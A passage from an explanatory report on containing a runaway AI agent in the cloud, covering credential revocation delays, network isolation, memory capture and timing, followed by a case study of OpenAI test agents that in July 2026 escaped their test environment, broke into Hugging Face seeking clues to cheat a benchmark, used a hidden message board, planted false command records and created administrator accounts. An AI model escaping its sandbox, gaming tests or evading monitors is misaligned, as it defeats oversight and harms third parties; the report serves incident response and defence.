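| Revoke credentials and live sessions | The operator notices, and copying tools that use the same login stop working | The agent uses its logins elsewhere or creates new ones |
| Stop automatic replacement | Very little | The cloud deletes the isolated machine as faulty and starts a fresh copy |
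| Cut the network, including open connections | Investigators can't see whom the agent would have contacted next | The attack continues |
| Copy memory | The attack continues during the copying, if the network is still open | Programs end or overwrite their notes and passwords |
| Snapshot disks | The copy lacks files written later | The operator may have erased files |
| Record hashes and custody | The hash describes an unfinished copy | Nobody can show that the copy stayed unaltered in the meantime |
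| Stop or delete the machine | Memory and temporary disks are gone | The customer keeps paying, and a mistake in the isolation could free the agent |

### Logins that outlive their cancellation

Programs in a cloud often use temporary credentials that expire after a few hours. AWS can't revoke these credentials, but it checks their permissions at every request, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. A customer can therefore make them useless by adding a rule that denies all actions.

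AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds such a rule. The rule blocks every session that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Later sessions work normally, so an agent that still has the underlying login can start another. Responders also have to remove the role (a set of permissions) attached to the machine, or the machine will keep getting new credentials.

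Google's equivalent tokens for service accounts last up to an hour by default, or 12 hours if the customer has extended them. Google Cloud says nobody can revoke them, so the customer has to disable the service account or deny its permissions, then wait at least an hour before re-enabling the account.

Even deleting a key can take time to cut off access. For *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon deleted ten Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. A minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another. Google first declined to fix this but reopened the report in May 2026 as an urgent bug. Service-account keys stopped working in about five seconds. Another researcher had found a four-second delay on AWS, during which an attacker could use a deleted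 key to create new credentials.

*Kubernetes incident response*, a checklist from the security company Wiz for the first hour of an incident, schedules replacing stolen logins for minutes 30 to 45. That seems late for an AI agent, which could try every password it holds within seconds.

### Replacement machines and open connections

Many customers let the cloud manage a group of identical machines and replace any that stop responding. An isolated machine looks broken, so the cloud may delete it, along with the evidence, and start another from the same image. If the agent is part of that image, the attack starts again. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* tells customers to remove the machine from its group before isolating it. AWS offers an automated procedure that puts the machine on standby and adjusts the group's minimum size.

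AWS customers can also turn on termination protection, which the cryptocurrency thieves used to slow their victims' clean-up. It doesn't work on Spot instances, the cheap machines that AWS can take back at any time.

Cutting a workload off from the network is hard because new firewall rules can leave existing connections open. The usual tool on AWS is a security group, a set of firewall rules attached to a machine. *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that new rules don't interrupt connections AWS is already tracking. An idle connection stays open for 350 seconds on the newest machines and five days on the others, unless the customer has changed the setting. A connection that keeps carrying data isn't idle, so a tunnel like the one ROME opened could survive indefinitely. Microsoft warns that new rules on Azure also apply only to new connections.

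AWS customers can cut existing connections with a network ACL, a separate set of rules that covers a whole section of their network. It takes effect immediately, but it may also disconnect healthy machines in the same section. AWS's automated procedure affects only the one machine. It first gives the machine rules that admit all incoming traffic, then replaces them with rules that block everything. The open rules come first because AWS doesn't normally track connections under them, and untracked connections drop when the rules change. On Google Cloud, removing the machine's external address cuts its connections to the outside.

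A hurried responder could miss that the automated AWS procedure does only a dry run by default, listing the changes it would make without making them. They could also miss that security groups don't filter requests to AWS's own domain-name service. An agent could send out stolen data by hiding it in the names it looks up, unless the customer has set up a separate firewall for those requests.

### Copying memory and disks

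A customer normally copies a machine's memory with software that runs inside the machine. Kauffman and Jakubowski use LiME, a module that loads into the core of the Linux operating system. The module has to match the system's version, so their procedure includes building modules in advance for the machine images the customer uses. An attacker who controls the operating system could interfere with the copying.

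Isolating a machine can also interfere with copying its memory. If AWS's command-line program isn't already on the machine, Kauffman and Jakubowski's scripts try to download it from the internet, which fails if someone has cut the connection. The copying tools also need permission to upload the results. Google Cloud's approach is to block all traffic except a connection from a single trusted machine on the customer's own network. A responder who prepares that route beforehand can isolate the machine first and still copy its memory.

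Memory is especially valuable when other records are missing. In one investigation Microsoft describes, a large company noticed suspicious traffic from an Azure machine but couldn't see what the attacker had done because nobody had switched on the necessary logs.

Disks are easier to preserve. Google Cloud can take a snapshot while the machine is running, and the training organisation SANS notes that a snapshot request either succeeds or fails, while a damaged physical drive may give a partial copy. But these snapshots cover only disks that the customer rents as a separate service. The temporary disks inside a GPU server, where customers often keep model files, must be copied separately before anyone stops the machine.

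Investigators then calculate a hash of each copy so they can later show that nobody has changed it. Microsoft recommends keeping the copies in storage that prevents changes, and the hashes and the disks' encryption keys in a separate key vault. Only the security team has access to the subscription that holds both. Microsoft's *CoC LAB Deployment*, a ready-made practice version of this setup, adds a legal hold and a log of who handled what.

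Kauffman and Jakubowski also use a separate account, partly because a thief may have used up the victim's quota of machines, leaving none for the investigation. They warn that their procedure isn't intended to produce evidence for a court. A hash proves that the copy hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the copying software captured the memory correctly.

### What the provider can do from underneath

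All these instructions are written for an account holder who wants to help. If the attacker owns the account, they control the firewall rules, snapshots and termination protection, so the provider has to act from outside the machine.

| Action | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel logins | Logins in its own account | Any login, or the whole account |
| Cut the network | Firewall rules and addresses | Equipment that carries the machine's traffic |
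| Freeze the machine | Pause a container, or ask the operating system to hibernate | Stop the virtual machine's processors |
| Copy ordinary memory | Software inside the machine | Hypervisor, if the design allows it |
| Copy separate disks | Yes | Yes, but it may be unable to decrypt them |
| Keep the physical server from its next customer | No, except by continuing to rent it | Yes |

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine by giving it no processor time. The machine's programs stop between two instructions, and its memory stays unchanged. Microsoft does this for maintenance, almost always for less than ten seconds and occasionally for about 30 seconds. Azure corrects the machine's clock afterwards, so an agent that compares the time before and after the pause could notice the gap.

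Live migration moves a running machine to another host. The hypervisor copies the memory while the machine works, then copies whatever changed during the first pass, and repeats this until little remains. Suppose a machine has 2,000 gigabytes of memory, the hypervisor copies two gigabytes a second, and the machine changes half a gigabyte a second. Each pass leaves a quarter as much to copy as the one before:

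2,000 → 500 → 125 → 31 → 8 gigabytes

The hypervisor then pauses the machine for about four seconds to copy the last eight gigabytes. The whole transfer takes 22 minutes. A provider could in principle write the same data to a file instead of another host, which would give investigators a consistent copy without any software inside the machine. AWS says its systems can't read an instance's memory, which rules out this method there.

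### GPU memory and encrypted memory

These techniques mostly fail on the machines that run large AI models. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* says that machines with GPUs can't migrate and have to stop. For most GPUs, the customer gets 60 minutes' notice. If a provider used its ordinary maintenance system for a quarantine, it would therefore warn the attacker an hour ahead. Azure's memory-preserving maintenance excludes its N series, which has GPUs.

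One reason is that the customer's virtual machine usually controls the whole GPU, so the hypervisor manages ordinary memory but not the GPU's. A busy GPU can also rewrite its memory far faster than a network can copy it, so repeated copying would never catch up. The provider would have to stop the GPU's work and then read the memory through the customer's driver, which the attacker may control.

Azure has let customers hibernate some GPU machines since March 2025, according to timiadebisi's *Hibernation is now Generally Available on GPU VMs!* (2025), a post on Microsoft's blog. Hibernation saves the machine's memory so that its programs can resume later. It is meant to save customers money and generally relies on the operating system to cooperate. It is therefore useful to a customer who wants to preserve their own machine, but not to a provider trying to preserve a machine run by a hostile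 customer.

Much of the data on a GPU may be easy to get elsewhere. If the attacker runs GLM-5.2 as published, anyone can download the same weights. The data about current conversations is more interesting, but it is in the model's internal format, and the agent program probably has the same conversations as plain text in ordinary memory. If the weights are secret or altered, however, the GPU may hold the only decrypted copy.

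A confidential machine encrypts its memory, so the hypervisor can pause the programs but can't make a readable copy of their memory. Google Cloud can migrate only two types of confidential machine, both with AMD processors. Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* reports that Microsoft is adding a similar feature, which moves the machine between hosts that have passed attestation. The feature keeps the memory protected during the move, so it won't help a provider read it. The provider's best option is probably to cut the network, leave the power on so that the memory keys survive, and seek help from somebody who can log in.

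### Three petabytes from a thousand servers

A server with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory. If it also has two terabytes of ordinary memory, a full copy at two gigabytes a second takes

(1,128 + 2,000) ÷ 2 = 1,564 seconds, or about 26 minutes

This assumes that somebody has found a way to read the GPU memory. Copying only the ordinary memory takes about 17 minutes.

Which order is better depends partly on how long the copying takes. Copying the memory of a small web server with 16 gigabytes takes eight seconds, so Kauffman and Jakubowski's procedure gives the attacker little extra time. On a large GPU server, the same procedure could let the attack continue for 17 minutes or more. Cutting the network first is clearly better there, provided the copying software has its own route out. The machine should also stay frozen during the copying if possible, or the first and last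 parts of the copy will come from different moments.

A thousand such servers hold about 3.1 petabytes. Copying it all would still take only 26 minutes if every server could write at full speed, but the storage system would have to accept two terabytes a second. At 100 gigabytes a second, copying would take nearly nine hours. Investigators would have to choose what to copy, for example the ordinary memory of every server and the GPU memory of a few.

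### Who else loses service

Containers from several customers may share one machine, which is common at resellers and marketplaces. AWS warns that changing the host's firewall affects every container on it. A rule for a single container avoids this but may not work if the attacker has escaped from the container to the host. Google Cloud recommends moving the other containers to another machine before isolating the suspect one. This protects the other containers' owners, but it takes time and could move a second infected container to an uninfected machine.

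Shared logins cause the same problem. Revoking a role's sessions on AWS locks out everyone who uses that role, and disabling a service account on Google Cloud immediately cuts off every workload that depends on it. AWS customers who know exactly which login the attacker has can instead deny access to one session or one user. With a hosted model, the action can be even narrower, since OpenAI can automatically stop a single conversation for some kinds of request. OpenAI cautions, though, that a flagged request needs review and that the flag doesn't establish that anyone broke a rule.

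The most worrying case is an account that also runs critical services. If an attacker took over an account that runs a hospital's appointment system, closing the account would stop the attack but also shut down the appointment system. AWS's *Containment* lists factors that responders should consider, which include availability, the possible damage, the need for evidence, and the time each measure takes, but it gives no rule for weighing them.

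A simple comparison can help. Let *p* be the chance that the suspect machine is the attacker's, *a* the hourly harm from leaving it connected, and *c* the hourly harm from disconnecting an innocent customer. Disconnecting makes sense if

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If the attack costs $100,000 an hour and a mistaken disconnection costs $10,000, the provider should act once it is about 9 per cent sure. If a mistake costs $500,000 an hour, it should be 83 per cent sure. When a critical service shares the machine with the attacker, disconnecting causes harm even if the provider is right, so the expected cost of the attack must exceed the full cost of disconnecting (*p* × *a* > *c*). In a real emergency these figures would be guesses, and money is a poor measure of the harm from a cancelled operation. But the comparison shows why a provider can reasonably cut a network connection on weak evidence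 if it can restore the connection within minutes, and why it should require much stronger evidence before deleting anything.

Gruetzemacher extends the idea to whole societies by dividing incidents into three classes of severity. Incidents in the mildest class require isolating particular systems. The most severe could justify shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction. A provider's ability to find the right machines matters most in the mildest class, where a precise response is possible.

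### A time budget

To stop an attack, somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a machine, decide what to do and then do it. No provider appears to have published times for all four stages of an AI incident, so these are the closest figures available.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new arrangements for its own most capable models. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

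| Stage | Nearest published figure | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | OpenAI's target for an alert, once its monitors pick something up |
| Attribution | 24 hours (median) | Worldstream's answers to official orders for information |
| Decision | 30 minutes | OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm |
| Execution | About 5 seconds | Google service-account keys in Leon's tests |
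| | About 30 seconds | The period ahead that AWS's session revocation covers |
| | Up to 23 minutes | Google API keys in Leon's tests |

OpenAI already knows which of its models it is monitoring, so attribution takes almost no time, and its two limits add up to an hour. A provider that starts from a complaint might need a day to identify the account. If it then took 30 minutes to decide and 30 seconds to act, the command would take less than a thousandth of the total time, so a faster one would barely help. Detection can take longer than everything else combined, and Axios reports that Anthropic's monitors never caught half of 40 simulated attacks in ten attempts.

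The most useful part of OpenAI's rule is that an unresolved alert leads to a pause by default, without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. In most organisations, the system would keep running. An agent could still send more than 61,000 requests in an hour at 17 a second, the rate in the largest LLMjacking case. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

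A cloud provider would have trouble copying the rule. OpenAI can read its models' reasoning, while a provider usually can't read its customers' memory or prompts. OpenAI also bears the cost itself, including monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a provider paused a customer by mistake, the customer would bear the cost and might sue.

Automatic action works best when the evidence is clear. By default, Google Cloud disables any service-account key that it finds exposed in public, without waiting for the customer. An exposed key is unsafe no matter who published it. Contact between a machine running GLM-5.2 and a bank is much more ambiguous, and most of the delay will come from people trying to find out what the machine was doing.

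### Stopping at once or watching first

The bank reasonably wants the provider to disconnect the studio's machine immediately. But an investigator who suspects that the agent has 19 other copies may also reasonably want to leave it running to see which addresses it contacts.

Watching the agent gives it more time to attack the bank, steal passwords and copy itself. It may also detect the monitoring. Google Cloud advises customers to consider whether an attacker who discovers an investigation might destroy data or workloads, and to delete the workload before investigating further if the risk is too high.

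But stopping one copy can warn the rest. If the copies exchange regular messages, the others can detect a sudden silence from the studio's machine and move or change their logins. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system could leave dormant copies on many devices and return when people relax their restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as a group of agents caught in a runaway loop, and a planned series of increasingly strong measures against a system deliberately resisting control.

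The distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to apply in the first hour, when nobody knows whether the behaviour is deliberate. A gradual response also gives a hostile system time to adapt between steps, so it works only if investigators learn more from each step than the system does.

Whether to keep watching depends mainly on whether investigators can find copies faster than the agent starts them. If they find three an hour and the agent starts one a day, they can locate all 20 within about seven hours, but if it starts four an hour, they fall further behind the longer they watch. Watching also makes more sense when the copy under observation is doing little harm and the provider can record its traffic. There is little reason to wait if the agent is attacking a hospital or if its traffic goes through a relay that hides the other copies.

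The provider could partly isolate the machine by blocking traffic to the bank, slowing the machine down and leaving open only the connections that might lead to other copies of the agent. The agent may notice, so the provider should copy the disks first and set a deadline for cutting the remaining connections, whatever the investigators have found by then.

Once investigators have located the copies, the providers should all act at the same time. Cancelling the agent's keys won't stop every copy at once, because a deleted Google API key could work for another 23 minutes. Disconnecting the machines that run the known copies first would keep those copies from using the keys during that time, but any copy investigators had missed could still use them.

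## A full case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the two companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's.

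The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Many of its tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents working on these looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test would score them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

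| Question | Answer | When somebody established it |
|---|---|---|
| Which account? | One belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal | By 13 July, at least as far as Modal |
| What kind of computation? | AI agents | By 16 July |
| Which AI system? | Several hundred agents on two OpenAI models | From 20 July |
| Where else did it run, and under whose control? | On OpenAI's own research machines, with accounts at four outside services | From 20 July |
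| Could anyone stop it with the evidence intact? | Mostly, but in stages | 13 to 29 July |

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's staff had identified a similar workload two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June because something in the research network was scanning for open connections. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using an internal store of software packages as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

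The agents' traffic overloaded the package store, which failed late on 4 July. This time, investigators found that someone had created an unauthorised user and taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June alert among several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, though in this case OpenAI's staff found the right workload and understood much of what it was doing. They may have thought scanning a network was normal for an agent in a hacking test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time.

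### Four days through a customer's account

Modal rents out computing power for AI work, including sandboxes for running code. One of its customers had put an application online that let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes without logging in. According to OpenAI, the agents first used it at 08:30 UTC on 9 July. They then used it as a relay and a base for the attack.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox. They run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The earliest is six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed use of the application, perhaps because the logs include preparations or failed attempts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the actions by day:

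| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The break-in began on 11 July. At 04:38, the agents obtained internal information from one of Hugging Face's servers, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a server. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They then copied four private code repositories.

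As with the relays in the address-tracing examples, the visible address led to a real customer who was not the operator. The application's label was also misleading, because it was CyberGym, the name of a public hacking test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July, saying that an unknown third party had set up the application and chosen the label, and that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests.

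METR found that on 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came directly from an OpenAI server. In hindsight, this was a clue to who was running the agents, a day before the break-in. But websites routinely block bots, and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its address was no reason to suspect an attack.

### What Modal could see, and when it acted

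Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the customer's mistake and said that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). This is consistent with OpenAI's report. The barriers between Modal's customers held, and the agents stayed inside one customer's container. However, this doesn't show whether Modal could have noticed the attack.

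Modal has not described what its monitoring recorded, but it presumably had the usual account and traffic records. OpenAI says the agents used the container to query other companies' services, pass requests through short-lived tunnels and post results on public websites. Such traffic would be much less unusual for an application that runs strangers' code than for an online shop. GPU readings wouldn't have helped either, because the models ran on OpenAI's machines and only their commands reached Modal.

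METR says that Hugging Face asked Modal on 13 July to lock the agents out of the sandbox. Modal does not appear to have published when it acted, or whether it had noticed anything before then. The agents may have lost access at 14:14 that day, the time of their last recovered action. If so, they had used the customer's account for about 102 hours.

The public learned of Modal's role about two weeks later. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI named the company in their late-July accounts, and Reuters was the first to report its involvement, according to Fortune (2026).

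Modal was one of several outside companies involved. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI counted four accounts at four services. The agents used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Each service could have seen at most part of the activity.

Stricter identity checks would probably not have led anyone to OpenAI. The agents used other people's accounts, and METR reports that OpenAI found no successful attempt to open new accounts at Hugging Face. Even a perfect check at Modal would have identified the customer who left the application open, not OpenAI.

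### An attack with no named culprit

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing who was behind them. Three days later, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes. It named no culprit and said the language model was "still not known". Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards disabled or one that anyone can download.

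Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, which were enough to recognise AI agents by their behaviour and reconstruct much of what they did, but not to identify the model. It first tried to analyse the events with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would normally take days.

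On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of the agents, but neither company connected the two. The public disclosure contained no addresses, hostnames or account names that OpenAI could have searched for.

Hugging Face later told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the name. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, a direct question about it could have saved three days.

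### The match on 20 July

The discovery began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's security tool detected unusual activity involving the package store's access permissions. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems, but nothing yet connected this activity to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI, linking them to the Hugging Face break-in might have taken much longer.

Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also found that agents in an earlier run had kept files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that its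 own agents were responsible.

The credentials alone would have been limited evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed in public, where another attacker could have found them. But Hugging Face also had the name of the OpenAI server and had come across the same storage account. That account's password had leaked too, so other people could have used it. Still, two unrelated attacks would be very unlikely to share the credentials, the account and a server inside OpenAI.

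OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were involved, 12 days after they began using Modal's customer as a relay. The two companies made the match by talking directly, as there was no exchange through which they shared indicators.

### How many agents took part

The published counts of agents differ widely because they measure different groups. METR's report makes it possible to reconcile them.

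| Agents | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | All agents that OpenAI launched in the ExploitGym tests from 7 July |
| About 1,200 | Those that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July |
| About 700 | Those that also took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 533 | Those on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent of which joined it |

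About 700 agents is therefore the best figure for the attack. The "tens of thousands" in Hugging Face's disclosure referred to automated actions, not agents. All METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it made mistakes, some of which they may not have caught.

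The attack continued after a large share of the agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 on 12 July. The agents that stopped included all 11 that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but doesn't know which. The number of recovered actions fell by about half that day, though METR thinks this was partly because the attack hadn't produced anything useful for cheating. The remaining agents got into Hugging Face's private network that evening and downloaded source code early the next morning.

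### Shutting the system down

OpenAI stopped the work in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | Blocked new runs, restricted the research sandboxes' network access and removed the package store from them |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work on the research model's family had stopped, and locked down its weights |
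| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference on the research model and on models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert on 19 July and the first step to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account, which staff deleted at 00:55 the next morning.

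The shutdown also interrupted unrelated work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI closed the container service it used for training. Some training resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks.

The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile. If all work on the family had stopped by 23 July, it isn't clear what training or inference on the research model was left to stop two days later. The derived models may account for some of it.

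The checkpoint of 29 July, a saved version of a model from some point in its training, is the clearest sign that the earlier report was incomplete. It was still running ten days after the alert and six days after staff had reported the family shut down. OpenAI says that it had little traffic but doesn't explain how staff found it. Nothing suggests that it had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI had advantages that a cloud provider lacks. It owned the models, could read their logs and had no reseller or false identity to deal with. But it probably didn't have a complete list of where each version was running. Searching by hash might not have found every copy, because a checkpoint's weights, and therefore its hash, differ from those of later versions.

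A more reliable check would start with the machines and require someone to account for every GPU in use, including those with almost no traffic. A cloud provider could help, because it knows which machines a customer rents. But if OpenAI had simply sent a provider its list on 23 July, the provider would probably have missed the same checkpoint.

### What the agents left behind

Stopping one family of models would not have been enough, because the attack could pass from one model to another through stored files even if the original agents were no longer running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. METR also found that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board after 13 July.

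In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. These steps may have mattered as much as stopping the models. Deleting only the research model's weights would have left working credentials and instructions that another agent could find and use.

Investigators had to preserve that material as evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and METR found more than 70,000 messages and files in the copy. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' containers restarted.

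The surviving records were not entirely trustworthy. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of commands, which the agents had planted in small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to deceive human investigators. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out.

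Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable check of the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's response was outside METR's remit. The evidence for the 27 June decision and the shutdown dates therefore comes from OpenAI's own account.

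### Whether the new monitoring would have helped

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The claim is plausible, because METR's excerpts show agents writing openly about cheating and about their secret message board more than two days before the breach. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't include the supporting test results.

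An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff received an alert and traced it to the right workload, but let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule of pausing work when an alert stays unresolved may therefore matter more than the monitor.
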